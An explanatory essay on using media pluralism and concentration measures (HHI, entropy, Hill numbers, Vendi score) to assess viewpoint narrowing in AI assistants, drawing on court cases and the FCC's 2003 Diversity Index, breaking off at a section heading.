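# Using media pluralism metrics to measure viewpoint narrowing in AI assistants

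## What media pluralism means and what narrowing in an assistant would be

Media pluralism means that the public has access to many independent media that together carry the range of views its members hold. Democracies pursue it through broadcasting law, merger control and ownership limits, and regulators have built indices to measure it. A typical index counts the companies that supply news and weights each by its audience.

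AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini raise a similar worry. People who once read about a public question in a newspaper can now ask an assistant. The answers of one model, or of all the leading models together, may cover too few viewpoints, meaning positions on a contested question together with the claims that support them. Whether the press indices can measure this depends first on what regulators wanted them to measure.

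### Why democracies regulate for pluralism

The U.S. Supreme Court gave an early American statement of the reason for media pluralism in *Associated Press v. United States* (1945). The Associated Press was a cooperative whose by-laws let member newspapers keep local rivals out, and its members argued that the First Amendment shielded them from antitrust law. The Court disagreed. It held that the amendment rests on the assumption that the public's welfare depends on information from "diverse and antagonistic sources", and that it gives private combinations no right to restrict that supply.

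European institutions go further and make the state responsible for the result. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2018)1 on media pluralism and transparency of media ownership* (2018) describes states as the ultimate guarantors of pluralism and asks them to monitor the variety of owners, of media types, and of the viewpoints of political, ideological, cultural and social groups.

*Measuring media plurality* (2012), by the British regulator Ofcom, treats plurality (the British term for pluralism) as a means to two ends. The first is that citizens can find, and do consume, a wide range of viewpoints. The second is that no single owner has too much influence over public opinion and the political agenda. Ofcom concentrated on the first, reasoning that well-informed citizens also help to limit an owner's influence, but one can be achieved without the other.

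### Two towns

Suppose two towns are debating whether to close their high streets to cars. The first town has two newspapers with rival owners, one campaigning for closure and the other against it. The second has a single newspaper, which sets out both cases fairly.

The two-paper town has external pluralism, which is variety across separate outlets, each of which may be one-sided. The one-paper town has internal pluralism, which is variety within a single outlet. Which town is better off depends partly on one's theory of democracy. *Diversity by design* (Helberger, 2011) links external diversity to the marketplace of ideas, in which opinions compete and readers judge between them, and internal diversity to the public sphere, in which citizens need a common forum that reflects their society.

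How far external pluralism can make up for a lack of internal pluralism is also a legal question. In *NIT S.R.L. v. the Republic of Moldova* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights considered a private television channel that had lost its licence because its news bulletins favoured the opposition Communists. The Court found, by fourteen votes to three, that this did not violate the channel's freedom of expression. It said that effective external pluralism may compensate for a one-sided broadcaster, but that it is not enough for several channels to exist; their overall output has to reflect, as far as possible, the variety of opinions in the society. Moldova had four other channels with national coverage, but this did not release NIT from its duty of balance.

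The European Court of Human Rights left the mix of the two kinds of pluralism to each state, and practice varies. Nearly all of the thirty-four states in its survey required political pluralism of public broadcasters. Twenty states or local jurisdictions extended the duty to private broadcasters, and fifteen did not. The judgment allows more of one kind of pluralism to make up for less of the other but sets no ratio, so anyone combining them in one index would have to choose one. Dissenting judges also regretted that the majority had paid so little attention to what digital change means for either kind.

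Napoli (1999), in *Deconstructing the diversity principle*, divided diversity differently, by where it is measured. Source diversity is variety in who speaks, content diversity is variety in what is said, and exposure diversity is variety in what people receive. The two-paper town has more source diversity. The towns have equal content diversity, since both arguments are in print in each. The one-paper town probably has more exposure diversity, because if every household in the other town takes only the paper it agrees with, no resident there reads both arguments. Yet the one-paper town does badly on Ofcom's second aim, because its editor could drop one side and nobody else would print it.

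Interest has shifted over time from the diversity of sources towards the diversity of exposure. Napoli (2011), in *Exposure Diversity Reconsidered*, argued that once outlets are plentiful, the information people consume matters more than the sources and content on offer. Exposure is harder to regulate, because governments cannot make people read newspapers they disagree with and, as Helberger points out, somebody has to decide how much exposure to how many sources is sufficient.

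Stasi (2021) notes that writers often use "pluralism" and "diversity" interchangeably, while some scholars use "pluralism" for sources and "diversity" for content. It is more convenient to use "pluralism" for the condition that regulators want and "diversity" for measurable variety in sources, content or exposure.

### Why the same question gets different answers

Each newspaper prints one text for all its readers, but an assistant writes a new one every time, so two residents who type the same question about the high street may get different answers.

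The reason is how the underlying language model produces text. *Generative AI and Democracy* (Helberger, de Vreese and colleagues, 2026) describes its output as the result of a statistical calculation that predicts the next word. More exactly, the model takes all the text so far and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

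Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.6 to "close", 0.3 to "keep" and 0.1 to "charge" after the words "The council should". Over many conversations, about six in ten answers will start by recommending closure. The rest of the text has to follow from the chosen word, so one early random choice can determine the position of the whole answer. The temperature setting controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely tokens. At the lowest temperature, the software always picks the most likely token, and the answers barely vary.

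Chance is only part of why an assistant's answers vary. The model calculates its answer from text that includes the wording of the question, earlier turns in the conversation, stored notes about the user, hidden instructions from the provider, and any web pages the assistant fetches, so changing any of these can change the answer. Assistants that run on the same model may also answer differently because their providers have set them up differently.

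A single answer is weak evidence about a model. If each answer has an independent chance *p* of presenting some viewpoint, the probability that *n* answers all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a viewpoint that appears in one answer out of ten, ten answers will all miss it about 35% of the time, and thirty answers about 4% of the time. An auditor who stopped at ten could easily report that a viewpoint is absent when a tenth of users receive it. An auditor could just as easily mistake varied wording for varied viewpoints, because sampling changes the wording even when the viewpoint stays the same. Twenty answers can differ in every sentence and still argue for the same thing.

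### Three levels of narrowing

"The assistant gives too few viewpoints" can mean three things. A single answer may cover few of the reasonable positions on a question. Researchers call the proportion it covers its Overton coverage. One model's answers, taken together, may cover few viewpoints however often people ask, which is called within-model narrowing. Different models may also give answers that cover the same few viewpoints, which is called across-model narrowing.

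Suppose there are four positions on the high street: close it to cars, keep it open, close it at weekends, or charge drivers. Three models answer questions about it. The table shows the number of positions covered under four invented patterns of answers.

| Pattern | One answer | Many answers from one model | Many answers from all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer argues one position, and the draw decides which | 1 | 4 | 4 |
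| Each model always argues one position, different from the others' | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| All three models always argue for closure | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every answer from every model sets out all four positions | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Models that each argue their own position are like the two-paper town with a third paper added. An assistant that picks its position at random has no real counterpart in print. It would be like a newspaper that chose each copy's editorial position at random. The town as a whole would receive all four arguments, but each resident who asked once would receive only one. Readers of a partisan newspaper usually know which side it is on, whereas these residents would not know in advance which side the assistant would take.

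The counts can never fall from left to right, because whatever one answer covers is also in the larger pool. Broad single answers therefore guarantee a broad pool, even if the models do not differ from one another. If all three models set out the same four positions, they would score as extremely narrow on a measure of how similar their answers are, but as having full coverage on a count of viewpoints. Neither measure is obviously wrong. If all three leave out a fifth position, such as moving the bus station so that fewer people need to drive in, a user will not find it by asking a second or third assistant.

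The Moldovan case shows why "covers" should mean more than the amount of time given to a side. NIT pointed out that 46% of the content of its bulletins concerned the governing alliance and only 20% concerned the Communists. The regulator monitored the main bulletin for five days and found that coverage of the Communists was positive or neutral, coverage of their opponents was mostly negative, and the people under attack had no chance to reply. The European Court of Human Rights accepted those findings. An assistant's answer could likewise spend most of its length on a position without ever stating the case for it.

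### The argument for borrowing the metrics

A press index is attractive for assistants because reading all their answers is impractical, and the index works from a list of suppliers and their audiences. The argument for applying it to assistants has five premises.

1. Regulators can count the voices. A voice is the unit that an index treats as one independent speaker, such as an outlet, an owner, a model or a provider.
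2. They can weight each voice by its influence on the public.
3. Separate voices are independent of one another.
4. The number of voices, so weighted, tracks the range of views that the public can hear.
5. Regulators can judge the resulting score against a standard that they can justify.

If all five hold, a regulator can tell from market data whether the public hears enough viewpoints, without reading any answers. If the fourth fails, the score will not measure narrowing, though it may still be useful as a measure of how concentrated power over opinion is.

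The following sections test these premises, none of which was secure even for the press. Counting speakers means deciding where one ends and the next begins. This is harder with assistants because one company may own the interface, another the model and a third the cloud computers it runs on (Dragomir, 2026, *Who Owns the Answer*). Ofcom recommended metrics of availability, consumption and impact, and considered consumption the most important, but what people read is at best indirect evidence of what influences them. Regulation such as an impartiality rule can also limit an owner's power to use a large audience.

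In 1945, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that morning newspapers with 96% of circulation used the Associated Press's service. Counting newspapers would therefore have overstated the number of independent accounts of distant events. AI models trained on much the same text could pose the same problem.

Policy has relied mostly on the assumption that more voices bring more views. *The FCC and the Problem of Diversity* (Forelle, 2015) reports that the Federal Communications Commission, the American broadcasting regulator, acknowledged in 2003 that people valued having many independently owned outlets largely as a means to diversity of viewpoint. The commission never said precisely how to identify or measure a viewpoint, which makes the assumption difficult to check. *Exposure diversity as a new cultural policy objective in the digital age* casts doubt on the assumptions that diverse sources lead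 to diverse content and that diverse content leads to diverse consumption. The two towns are a small counterexample, because one has two outlets and the other has one, yet the same two arguments are in print in both.

Ofcom conceded that deciding how much plurality is sufficient takes subjective judgement. Competition authorities have economic tests for when a market is too concentrated, but Ofcom found no equivalent test for plurality and no consensus on how much is enough.

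### What is different about assistants from the start

Assistants are also harder to observe than broadcasters, whichever index is used. The Moldovan regulator could record NIT's bulletins, and NIT could watch the same recordings and dispute the regulator's conclusions. An assistant writes a new answer for each user, and that answer may exist only in the user's account and the provider's logs. Outsiders can ask their own questions as often as they like, but this gives them only a sample of what the assistant might say under their wording and settings, from which they have to infer what it told other people.

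The other difference is that an assistant may draw on the very outlets it displaces. Helberger and colleagues list competition from virtual assistants and AI search summaries among the threats to the economic viability of journalism. Dragomir cites a Pew Research Center analysis of 68,879 Google searches by 900 American adults in 2025. Users clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared and in 15% when none did. They clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits where one appeared. This gap does not prove that summaries took readers away, because the analysis covered all kinds of searches, not only searches for news, and Google may show summaries for just those questions that a short text can answer. The gap is consistent with publishers' fears, though. In a Reuters Institute survey that Dragomir also reports, 280 digital leaders expected traffic from search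 to fall by more than 40% within three years.

An assistant that relies partly on its competitors' reporting creates a problem that doesn't arise in a simple count of newspapers. Suppose residents of the two-paper town start asking an assistant about the high street, the assistant takes its facts from the two papers, and one of the papers then closes because it has too few readers. A regulator who counts the assistant as a voice will still count two, although only one newsroom is left to send a reporter to the council meeting.

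## Turning shares into a concentration score

Once a regulator has decided which voices to count and measured their audiences, it has a list of shares. To compare two markets, or one market before and after a newspaper closes, it needs a rule that turns each list into a single number. Economists and ecologists devised several such rules separately, and many of them turned out to be the same.

The arithmetic works on any shares that add up to one, such as each assistant's share of all use or each viewpoint's share of all answers. Press regulators usually score audiences, but researchers studying assistants can also score the answers themselves. In *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models*, France and Albinsson (2026) did this with human and model descriptions of American cities.

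### From a list of shares to one number

In *Concentration measures as an element in testing the structure-conduct-performance paradigm*, du Pisanie (2013) tested such rules on a hypothetical market in which five sellers have 35%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 5% of sales. In the table, pᵢ is the share of seller i as a fraction.

| Measure | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Simple count | number of sellers with any share | 5 |
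| Top-four share | p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄, largest first | 0.95 |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) | Σ pᵢ² | 0.265 |
| Shannon entropy | −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ | 1.43 |
| Effective number, from HHI | 1 / Σ pᵢ² | 3.77 |
| Effective number, from entropy | exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) | 4.18 |

A simple count gives a seller with 5% the same weight as one with 35%. The top-four share, by contrast, depends only on the four largest sellers. Adajar, Berndt and Conti (2019) point out in *The Surprising Hybrid Pedigree of Measures of Diversity and Economic Concentration* that it stays the same whether a market has ten firms or ten thousand, if the four largest hold the same total. The choice of four is also arbitrary. In a market with four assistants, the top-four share is always 100%, even if one of them has nearly all the users.

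The HHI uses every share, but squaring makes large shares count for more. The biggest seller contributes 0.1225 to the total of 0.265, and the smallest only 0.0025. Competition authorities usually work in percentages, which multiplies the score by 10,000 and gives this market 2,650. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, American merger guidelines set the threshold for a highly concentrated market at 2,500 in 2010 and lowered it to 1,800 in 2023. Four equally used assistants would score exactly 2,500.

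Adajar and colleagues trace the sum of squared shares to two economists. Albert Hirschman used its square root in 1945 to study foreign trade, and Orris Herfindahl reinvented it in 1950 for the steel industry. Between those dates, the statistician Edward Simpson published the same sum in a one-page note on measuring diversity. In his version, the shares are squared because the sum is the probability that two individuals drawn at random from a habitat belong to the same species; for three individuals, the shares would be cubed.

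Simpson's interpretation also applies to assistants. If the shares are those of viewpoints among answers, the HHI is the probability that two randomly chosen answers give the same viewpoint. Economists also justify the HHI by linking it to a harm, high prices, but this justification does not carry over. Adajar and colleagues show that, in a standard model where firms sell an identical product and each chooses its output taking its rivals' output as given, the industry's profit margin rises in proportion to the HHI. No comparable result links the HHI of viewpoints to a harm to public debate. The same is true when the formula is applied to media, as in the Diversity Index of the FCC's *2002 Biennial Regulatory Review* (2003).

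Shannon entropy comes from information theory. A category with share p has a "surprise" of −ln p, which is small for common categories and large for rare ones, and entropy is the average surprise. It is zero for a single category and ln n for n equal ones. The scale is hard to read because few people would guess that 0.69 represents two equal viewpoints and 1.39 represents four.

Both measures can be converted to an effective number, which is the number of equally sized categories that would give the same score. Two equal viewpoints have an effective number of 2, and four have 4. The five sellers are about as concentrated as 3.77 equal ones by the HHI, or 4.18 by entropy. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) scored the claims in models' answers with the exponential of entropy, partly because it let them say that one model is "twice as diverse" as another.

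### How a score should respond to change

The economists Leslie Hannah and John Kay proposed several criteria for concentration measures in 1977. The best known is that concentration must rise when two firms merge. The HHI meets this criterion because, when firms with shares a and b merge, (a + b)² replaces a² + b² in the sum, which raises the score by 2ab. The 2010 American guidelines, reprinted in *Designing An Industrial Policy For Developing Countries* (2019), give the example of firms with 5% and 10%, whose merger adds 2 × 5 × 10 = 100 points.

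Concentration should also rise when customers switch from a smaller firm to a larger one. If a fraction t of the market moves from a firm with share b to a larger one with share a, the HHI rises by 2t(a − b + t), which is always positive.

A new firm of below-average size should lower concentration if the existing firms all lose the same proportion of their share. An entrant with share e changes an HHI of H to (1 − e)²H + e². In the five-seller market, an entrant with 10% lowers the score from 0.265 to 0.225. An entrant with more than about 42% would raise it, so a very popular new assistant could increase concentration even though it adds a voice.

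The last criterion compares whole markets using a curve of cumulative share, with sellers added from largest to smallest. If one market's curve lies above another's all the way along, its concentration score must be higher. When the curves cross, the criterion doesn't determine which market is more concentrated, and different measures may rank them differently.

du Pisanie tried these criteria on eleven hypothetical markets. The HHI and entropy met them every time, but the top-firm shares did not. When an even two-seller market became a 70–30 one, for example, the top-four share stayed at 100%. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, failed as well. It is zero for a monopoly, because a single firm has nobody to be unequal to, and it is also zero for a hundred equal firms. A regulator who measured inequality among assistants could therefore report a perfect score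 on the day the last competitor closed.

The criteria on switching and entry seem sensible for viewpoints, because answers that move from a rare view to a common one narrow what people hear, and a new minority view widens it. With viewpoints, a "merger" instead happens when the person sorting the answers decides that two positions are one, which raises the score by the same 2ab as a takeover would.

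*Advertising Restrictions and Market Concentration in the Cigarette Industry* lists a further condition from Hannah and Kay: the smaller a firm's share becomes, the less it should affect the measure. This makes sense for market power, since a tiny cigarette company can hardly move the price, though Adajar and colleagues note that small firms sometimes keep large ones in check. The condition is harder to accept for viewpoints, because someone who cares about pluralism may worry most about views that few answers mention, and a measure that meets the condition will barely change when those views disappear.

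The HHI is not the only index that meets such criteria. Adajar and colleagues report that Marshall Hall and Nicolaus Tideman, who listed their own axioms in 1967, found that other indices also met them and concluded that there was no best measure. *The Herfindahl Index in Theory and Practice* is more critical of judging measures by axioms. It argues that a concentration measure is valuable only if theory or evidence connects it to competitive performance, and that its mathematical properties cannot establish that connection. If that is right, a viewpoint index needs its own evidence, for instance that people in higher-scoring information environments know more of the arguments on each side.

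Kvålseth (2026), in *The new rank-based concentration index*, objects that the HHI misstates how much distributions differ in concentration, even when it ranks them correctly. Suppose there are four viewpoints. The HHI is 0.25 if they are equally common and 1 if one has every answer. Halfway between these distributions, one viewpoint has 62.5% of answers and the others have 12.5% each. We would expect the score to be halfway too, at 0.625, but the HHI is only 0.4375. Kvålseth's alternative divides the largest share by 1, the next by 2, the next by 3 and so on, then adds the results. It gives the halfway distribution a score halfway between the other two. But this advantage disappears when Kvålseth converts the index to an effective number, so it is of limited help to those who want a score in units of viewpoints.

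### Hill numbers

The count and the effective numbers belong to one family, which ecologists call Hill numbers after Mark Hill, who introduced them in 1973. The formula has one adjustable setting, the order q:

D(q) = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

When q is 0, every category with any share adds 1 to the sum, so the result is the number of those categories. When q is 1, the exponent would involve dividing by zero, but the result approaches the exponential of entropy as q gets closer to 1. When q is 2, the result is 1/HHI. As q grows without limit, the result approaches 1 divided by the largest share. For the five sellers, these four scores are 5, 4.18, 3.77 and 2.86. The score always falls as q rises, unless all the shares are equal. The top-four share is not a member of this family.

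The order sets how much rare categories count. Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and Diversity*, illustrates this with the great apes. There are eight species, but 99.99% of individual apes are human, so the diversity is 8 at order 0 and barely above 1 at order 2. Both figures are correct, but a conservationist would want the first, and someone predicting the species of a randomly chosen ape would want the second.

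The same choice arises with viewpoints. An assistant that argues for one position in 997 answers out of a thousand, and for three others once each, scores 4 at order 0 and about 1.01 at order 2. A high order is better for measuring what people usually hear, while a low order is better for checking whether a view has vanished, although that takes a very large sample.

Leinster warns that a researcher may pick the order q that best supports a desired conclusion, and recommends plotting the score for all orders at once, which gives a diversity profile. If one profile lies above another throughout, the choice of q does not affect their ranking. But profiles often cross, and then the ranking depends on q. Leinster cites data on marine organisms from sixteen sites on the Norwegian continental shelf, where the profiles crossed for at least 53 of the 120 pairs of sites. A ranking of AI models could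 be just as sensitive to q.

### When categories resemble one another

*Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) separates diversity into the number of categories, how evenly they share the total, and how different they are from each other. Hill numbers reflect only the first two. Closing a high street every day and closing it only at weekends therefore count as two viewpoints, just as closing it and keeping it open do, even though the first pair is more similar.

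Rao's quadratic entropy brings in the differences. The analyst gives every pair of categories a dissimilarity dᵢⱼ, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different, and computes

Q = Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

This is the average dissimilarity of two answers drawn at random. If all distinct categories are completely different, Q equals 1 − HHI. Ecologists can take the dissimilarities from biology. *Contrasting Taxonomic and Phylogenetic Diversity Responses to Forest Modifications* used both the classification of species and their evolutionary relationships in a study of South African forest. Opinions about traffic have no evolutionary relationships, so somebody has to judge how dissimilar they are.

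Q is hard to interpret near the top of its range because each doubling of the number of views adds less to it. Two, four and eight completely different views with equal shares give scores of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. The formula 1/(1 − Q) converts these scores back to 2, 4 and 8.

The Vendi score, proposed for machine learning in *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022), requires no categories. It starts from individual answers and a function that gives the similarity of any two of them. The calculation has four steps.

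1. Put the similarities of all n answers into an n × n table, with 1s on the diagonal because each answer is identical to itself.
2. Divide every entry by n.
3. Compute the eigenvalues of the table. These are numbers that summarise how much of the variation lies along each independent direction. For a valid similarity function, none is negative and they add up to 1, so they behave like shares.
4. Take the exponential of their Shannon entropy.

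If the answers fall into groups that are identical inside and completely different from one another, the eigenvalues are the groups' shares, and the Vendi score equals the ordinary effective number. For two answers with a similarity of 0.5, the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, and the Vendi score is 1.75, while the Rao-based effective number is 1.33. Both are measured in "effective" answers, but they weight similarity differently, so the two scores cannot be compared with each other. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the method to every order q, which controls sensitivity to rare items as it does in Hill numbers.

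Friedman and Dieng also show that the Vendi score detects combinations of features that average dissimilarity misses. Suppose answers about the high street differ in position (close or keep open) and in reason (air quality or trade). Two answers have a similarity of 1 if they share both, 0.5 if they share one, and 0 if they share neither. In one town, half the answers favour closure because of air quality and half oppose it because of trade. In another, all four combinations are equally common, including closure to attract shoppers and opposition because traffic would pollute other streets. The average dissimilarity is 0.5 in both towns, but the Vendi score is 2 in the first and 2.83 in the second. If a viewpoint is a position together with the claims that support it, the Vendi score describes the second town better than the average does.

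The weak point is the similarity function, which the user chooses. It is often based on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes to represent a text. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) describes the Vendi score as one of several measures that work on such lists. A function based mainly on vocabulary would rate "the council should close the high street" and "the council should not close the high street" as nearly identical, so the score would show little diversity even in a fierce debate.

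### Four equally used assistants

Suppose four assistants each have a quarter of all use, there are four viewpoints on the high street, and every answer gives one of those viewpoints. The effective number "within" an assistant is calculated from that assistant's answers only, and the "pooled" number from all four assistants' answers together.

| What the assistants do | Within each assistant | Pooled | Pooled ÷ within |
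|---|---|---|---|
| Each gives every view equally often | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Each always gives a single view, different from the others' | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| All always give the same view | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If each assistant gives all four views equally often, each view makes up a quarter of the answers, both within each assistant and in the pool. The HHI is then 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and the effective number of views is 4. If each assistant gives only one view, and no two give the same one, the HHI within each assistant is 1, but the pool is still split equally among the four views. Hill numbers of every order give the same results in these cases because all the views that appear have equal shares.

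A pooled score of 4 can therefore mean either that each assistant offers all four views or that each offers a different one. A resident can hear every argument from one assistant only in the first case.

Ecologists meet the same problem when they combine several habitats, and they treat the pooled score as the product of diversity within habitats and diversity between them. *Distance-Based Functional Diversity Measures and Their Decomposition* defines the between score as the pooled score divided by the within score. *Classifying Measures of Biological Variation* notes that the within score never exceeds the pooled one, so the ratio is at least 1. For the four assistants, it is 4 when they specialise and 1 when they do not. The ratio isn't sufficient by itself either, because it is 1 both when every assistant gives all the views and when every assistant gives the same one, so an auditor needs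 both the within score and the pooled score.

Market data are less informative still. All three rows describe a market of four equal assistants with an HHI of 2,500, whatever the assistants say. Except by coincidence, the effective number of assistants equals the effective number of viewpoints only when each assistant has one view of its own. Leinster gives the general rule for groups that share no categories: at order 1, the pooled effective number is the effective number of groups multiplied by a weighted average of the effective numbers within them. If each assistant has a single view and no two agree, the effective numbers within are all 1, so the effective numbers of assistants and viewpoints are equal. The two-paper town meets this condition, but assistants that each give several views, or that give the same views as one another, do not.

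When answers can contain more than one view, the within score can't distinguish an assistant that covers several views in each answer from one that covers them only across answers. If the analyst credits a quarter of a balanced answer to each of four views, an assistant that always presents all four gets a score of 4, and so does one that picks a single view at random each time. Each answer therefore needs its own score as well.

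### Three assistants of unequal size

Real assistants differ in popularity, and their views overlap. Suppose assistant X has 70% of use, Y has 20% and Z has 10%. They give four viewpoints on the high street: close it every day (A), close it at weekends (B), keep it open (C) or charge drivers (D). X gives A in 80% of its answers and B in 20%. Y gives A and B equally often, and Z gives C and D equally often.

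Before pooling the answers, the analyst decides how much weight to give each assistant. With equal weights, A's share is the plain average of 80%, 50% and 0%, or 43.3%. With usage weights, it is 0.7 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% + 0.1 × 0%, or 66%. The analyst also decides whether to count A and B as separate views or as versions of one view.

| Weights and coding | A | B | C | D | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
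| Equal, A and B separate | 43.3% | 23.3% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0.298 | 3.36 |
| Usage, A and B separate | 66% | 24% | 5% | 5% | 0.498 | 2.01 |
| Equal, A and B as one view | 66.7% together | – | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0.500 | 2.00 |
| Usage, A and B as one view | 90% together | – | 5% | 5% | 0.815 | 1.23 |

The answers are the same in every row. Weighting by usage lowers the effective number from 3.36 to 2.01, and merging A and B instead lowers it to 2.00. Doing both lowers it to 1.23, little more than a single view.

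Equal weights describe what is on offer. They suit a resident who consults all three assistants or picks one at random, and they count Z as much as X even though few people use Z. Usage weights describe a typical answer that somebody receives, which is closer to exposure diversity. Using them assumes that shares of total use also hold for this question, which could easily be wrong because Z might be small overall but popular with people who follow local planning. Usage weights also treat each answer as equally influential, whether the user is deciding how to vote or finishing a school assignment.

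Whether A and B count as one view depends on the purpose of the analysis. Both are forms of closure to somebody asking whether the council should ban cars at all, but they are opposites to a commuter who drives through on weekdays. By the merger formula, combining them adds 2 × 0.66 × 0.24 = 0.317 to the usage-weighted HHI. An analyst who wants a compromise can use Rao's measure and set the dissimilarity of A and B at 0.5, keeping the other pairs at 1. The effective number, 1/(1 − Q), is then 2.51 with equal weights and 1.52 with usage weights. This avoids an all-or-nothing decision, but choosing 0.5 is as much a judgement as choosing the codes was.

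The score also depends on the order. With usage weights and four separate views, the effective number is 4 at order 0, 2.50 at order 1 and 2.01 at order 2. Here one view has 66% of the answers and three others share the rest, but an even split between two views would score almost the same at order 2 (2.00). A score near two therefore doesn't show that people hear two views about equally often. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) give the same warning in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, and read the effective number alongside the share of the most common category.

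Splitting the score shows where the variety comes from. If an assistant is picked in proportion to its use, two of its answers agree with a probability of 0.7 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.626, which corresponds to a within number of 1.60. The pooled number of 2.01 is only about 1.26 times as large. A typical user who tried the other assistants would therefore gain less variety than one might expect from three brands, and most of the gain would come from Z.

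A regulator with market data but without the assistants' answers would see only the 70%, 20% and 10% shares. Their HHI is 0.54, or 5,400 on the official scale, which is equivalent to 1.85 equal-sized assistants. That looks like a fair guide to viewpoints if the right figure for viewpoints is 2.01, and a poor one if it is 1.23 or 3.36. To find out which figure is right, the regulator would have to read the answers and decide what counts as a different view.

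## The US Diversity Index and why a court rejected it

In 2003 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) tried to measure viewpoint diversity in local media markets with its Diversity Index. It scored each market using lists of outlets and their owners and a survey of where Americans got local news. The FCC (2003) said in its news release that the index left out the views an outlet expressed because of First Amendment concerns.

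The FCC wanted to use the index to support new limits on cross-ownership, where one company owns different kinds of media in the same market. Since 1975 it had banned companies from buying both a daily newspaper and a broadcast station in the same place, whatever its size. It now wanted limits only where a merger would endanger the range of views. The new limits never took effect. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended them and then sent them back to the FCC in *Prometheus Radio Project v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004).

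### From a survey to a score

The FCC began with a Nielsen survey that asked people in 3,136 households what sources they had used in the past seven days for local news and current affairs. It dropped magazines from the results because most cover national news and only 0.6% of respondents called them their main source. It also dropped cable television because it suspected that people were confusing cable channels with broadcast stations that reached them by cable. Of those who got local news from television, 46.4% said it came from cable or satellite channels. But when Nielsen asked viewers of cable news which channels they had watched, only 6.1% of the answers were local cable news channels.

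The FCC used the remaining answers to weight television at 33.8%, newspapers at 28.8%, radio at 24.9% and the internet at 12.5%. It used other survey answers to divide newspapers into dailies and weeklies, and the internet into cable and telephone connections. The table applies the weights to "Anytown, USA", an invented market from the news release.

| Medium | Weight | Outlets in Anytown | Share of each outlet |
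|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast television | 33.8% | 8 | 4.2% |
| Radio | 24.9% | 26 | 1.0% |
| Daily newspapers | 20.2% | 2 | 10.1% |
| Weekly newspapers | 8.6% | 1 | 8.6% |
| Internet by telephone line (dial-up, DSL) | 10.2% | 1 | 10.2% |
| Internet by cable | 2.3% | 1 | 2.3% |

The calculation has three steps.

1. Divide each medium's weight equally among its outlets, as in the last column.
2. Add together the shares of all the outlets that one company owns, whatever the medium.
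3. Square each owner's total and add up the squares, as in the HHI.

One company in Anytown owns two television stations and three radio stations, which gives it about 11.3% of the market and adds about 128 points to the score. If the television and radio stations had separate owners, they would add about 80. The news release gives a total of 738 for the town, but it counts dailies as 80.3% of the newspaper share, while the final order uses 70.3%, which lowers the total to about 675. The FCC also borrowed its concentration bands from merger control, so a market below 1,000 was unconcentrated and one at 1,800 or more was highly concentrated.

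To set the limits, the FCC scored every market with one to five television stations, every market with 15 or 20, and ten random markets of each size from six to ten. It then recalculated the scores after several kinds of merger. The average market with five television stations scored 911. A merger between a newspaper and a television station raised that score by 223 to 1,134, while a merger between two television stations raised it by only 91.

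The FCC banned all cross-ownership in markets with three or fewer television stations and dropped its cross-media limits in markets with nine or more. In markets with four to eight, a company could own a daily newspaper, one television station and half the radio stations that a separate rule allowed, but it could not own a newspaper and two television stations.

### Why the FCC made these choices

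A simple count of voices treats every merger as the same loss. The FCC preferred the HHI because it makes the loss depend on the size of both companies. The FCC reasoned that if newspapers are twice as important as television stations, a newspaper buying a station does twice as much harm as one station buying another.

The FCC illustrated why separate owners matter with an example about a sports stadium. Suppose the local newspaper and television stations favour borrowing money to build it and ignore the opponents. A radio station with a different owner can still carry the opponents' case, and might report that the other media are ignoring it. This helps only people who also listen to that station, but the average survey respondent used about three kinds of media for local news.

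The Consumer Federation of America objected that different media do different jobs. Television breaks stories and newspapers follow them up, so for many people one does not replace the other. The FCC answered that this did not matter, because people who use several media will probably still hear a view that one of them refuses to carry. That is a fair answer to the worry that a view will disappear entirely, but it is less convincing if the worry is that people will never hear the full argument, since a short radio bulletin can mention a policy's opponents without explaining why they object.

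The FCC gave several reasons for treating all television stations, or all newspapers, as equal. It wanted to know whether a view could reach the public, which depends on the outlets available. Audiences can change, since a station that plays rock music today could switch to news. Total audience is a poor guide to news audience, because a station may be popular for its films and sport. The FCC thought that measuring the news audience directly would require it to decide which programmes were news, and it saw constitutional problems in doing so.

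The FCC also admitted that the index was imprecise and a "useful tool only in the aggregate". It would use the index to see what typical markets looked like and then write general rules, never to judge a particular merger in a particular town. Errors in individual towns matter less this way, provided that they are not all in the same direction.

Equal shares do push one way. If *n* outlets have separate owners and shares pᵢ, then

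Σ pᵢ² = 1/n + Σ (pᵢ − 1/n)²

The last term is zero if the shares are equal and positive if they are not. Assuming equal shares therefore gives the lowest possible estimate of concentration, as Goldfarb (2007) pointed out to Congress in *FCC Media Ownership Rules*. The FCC had claimed that its assumptions were the most conservative available. The underestimate can be large. In Fargo, North Dakota, four companies owned all the radio stations and had 50.8%, 40.2%, 7% and 2% of the market. Their HHI is about 4,250, whereas four equal owners would score 2,500.

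The weights also depended on which survey question the FCC used. Nielsen had also asked people for their main source of news, and using those answers would have raised television's weight to 57.8%. A merger of two television stations in a five-station market would then have added 267 points instead of 91. The FCC rejected these figures because the question mixed local with national news. But under the question it did use, a radio bulletin heard once in a week counted as much as a newspaper read every morning.

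### What the court found wrong

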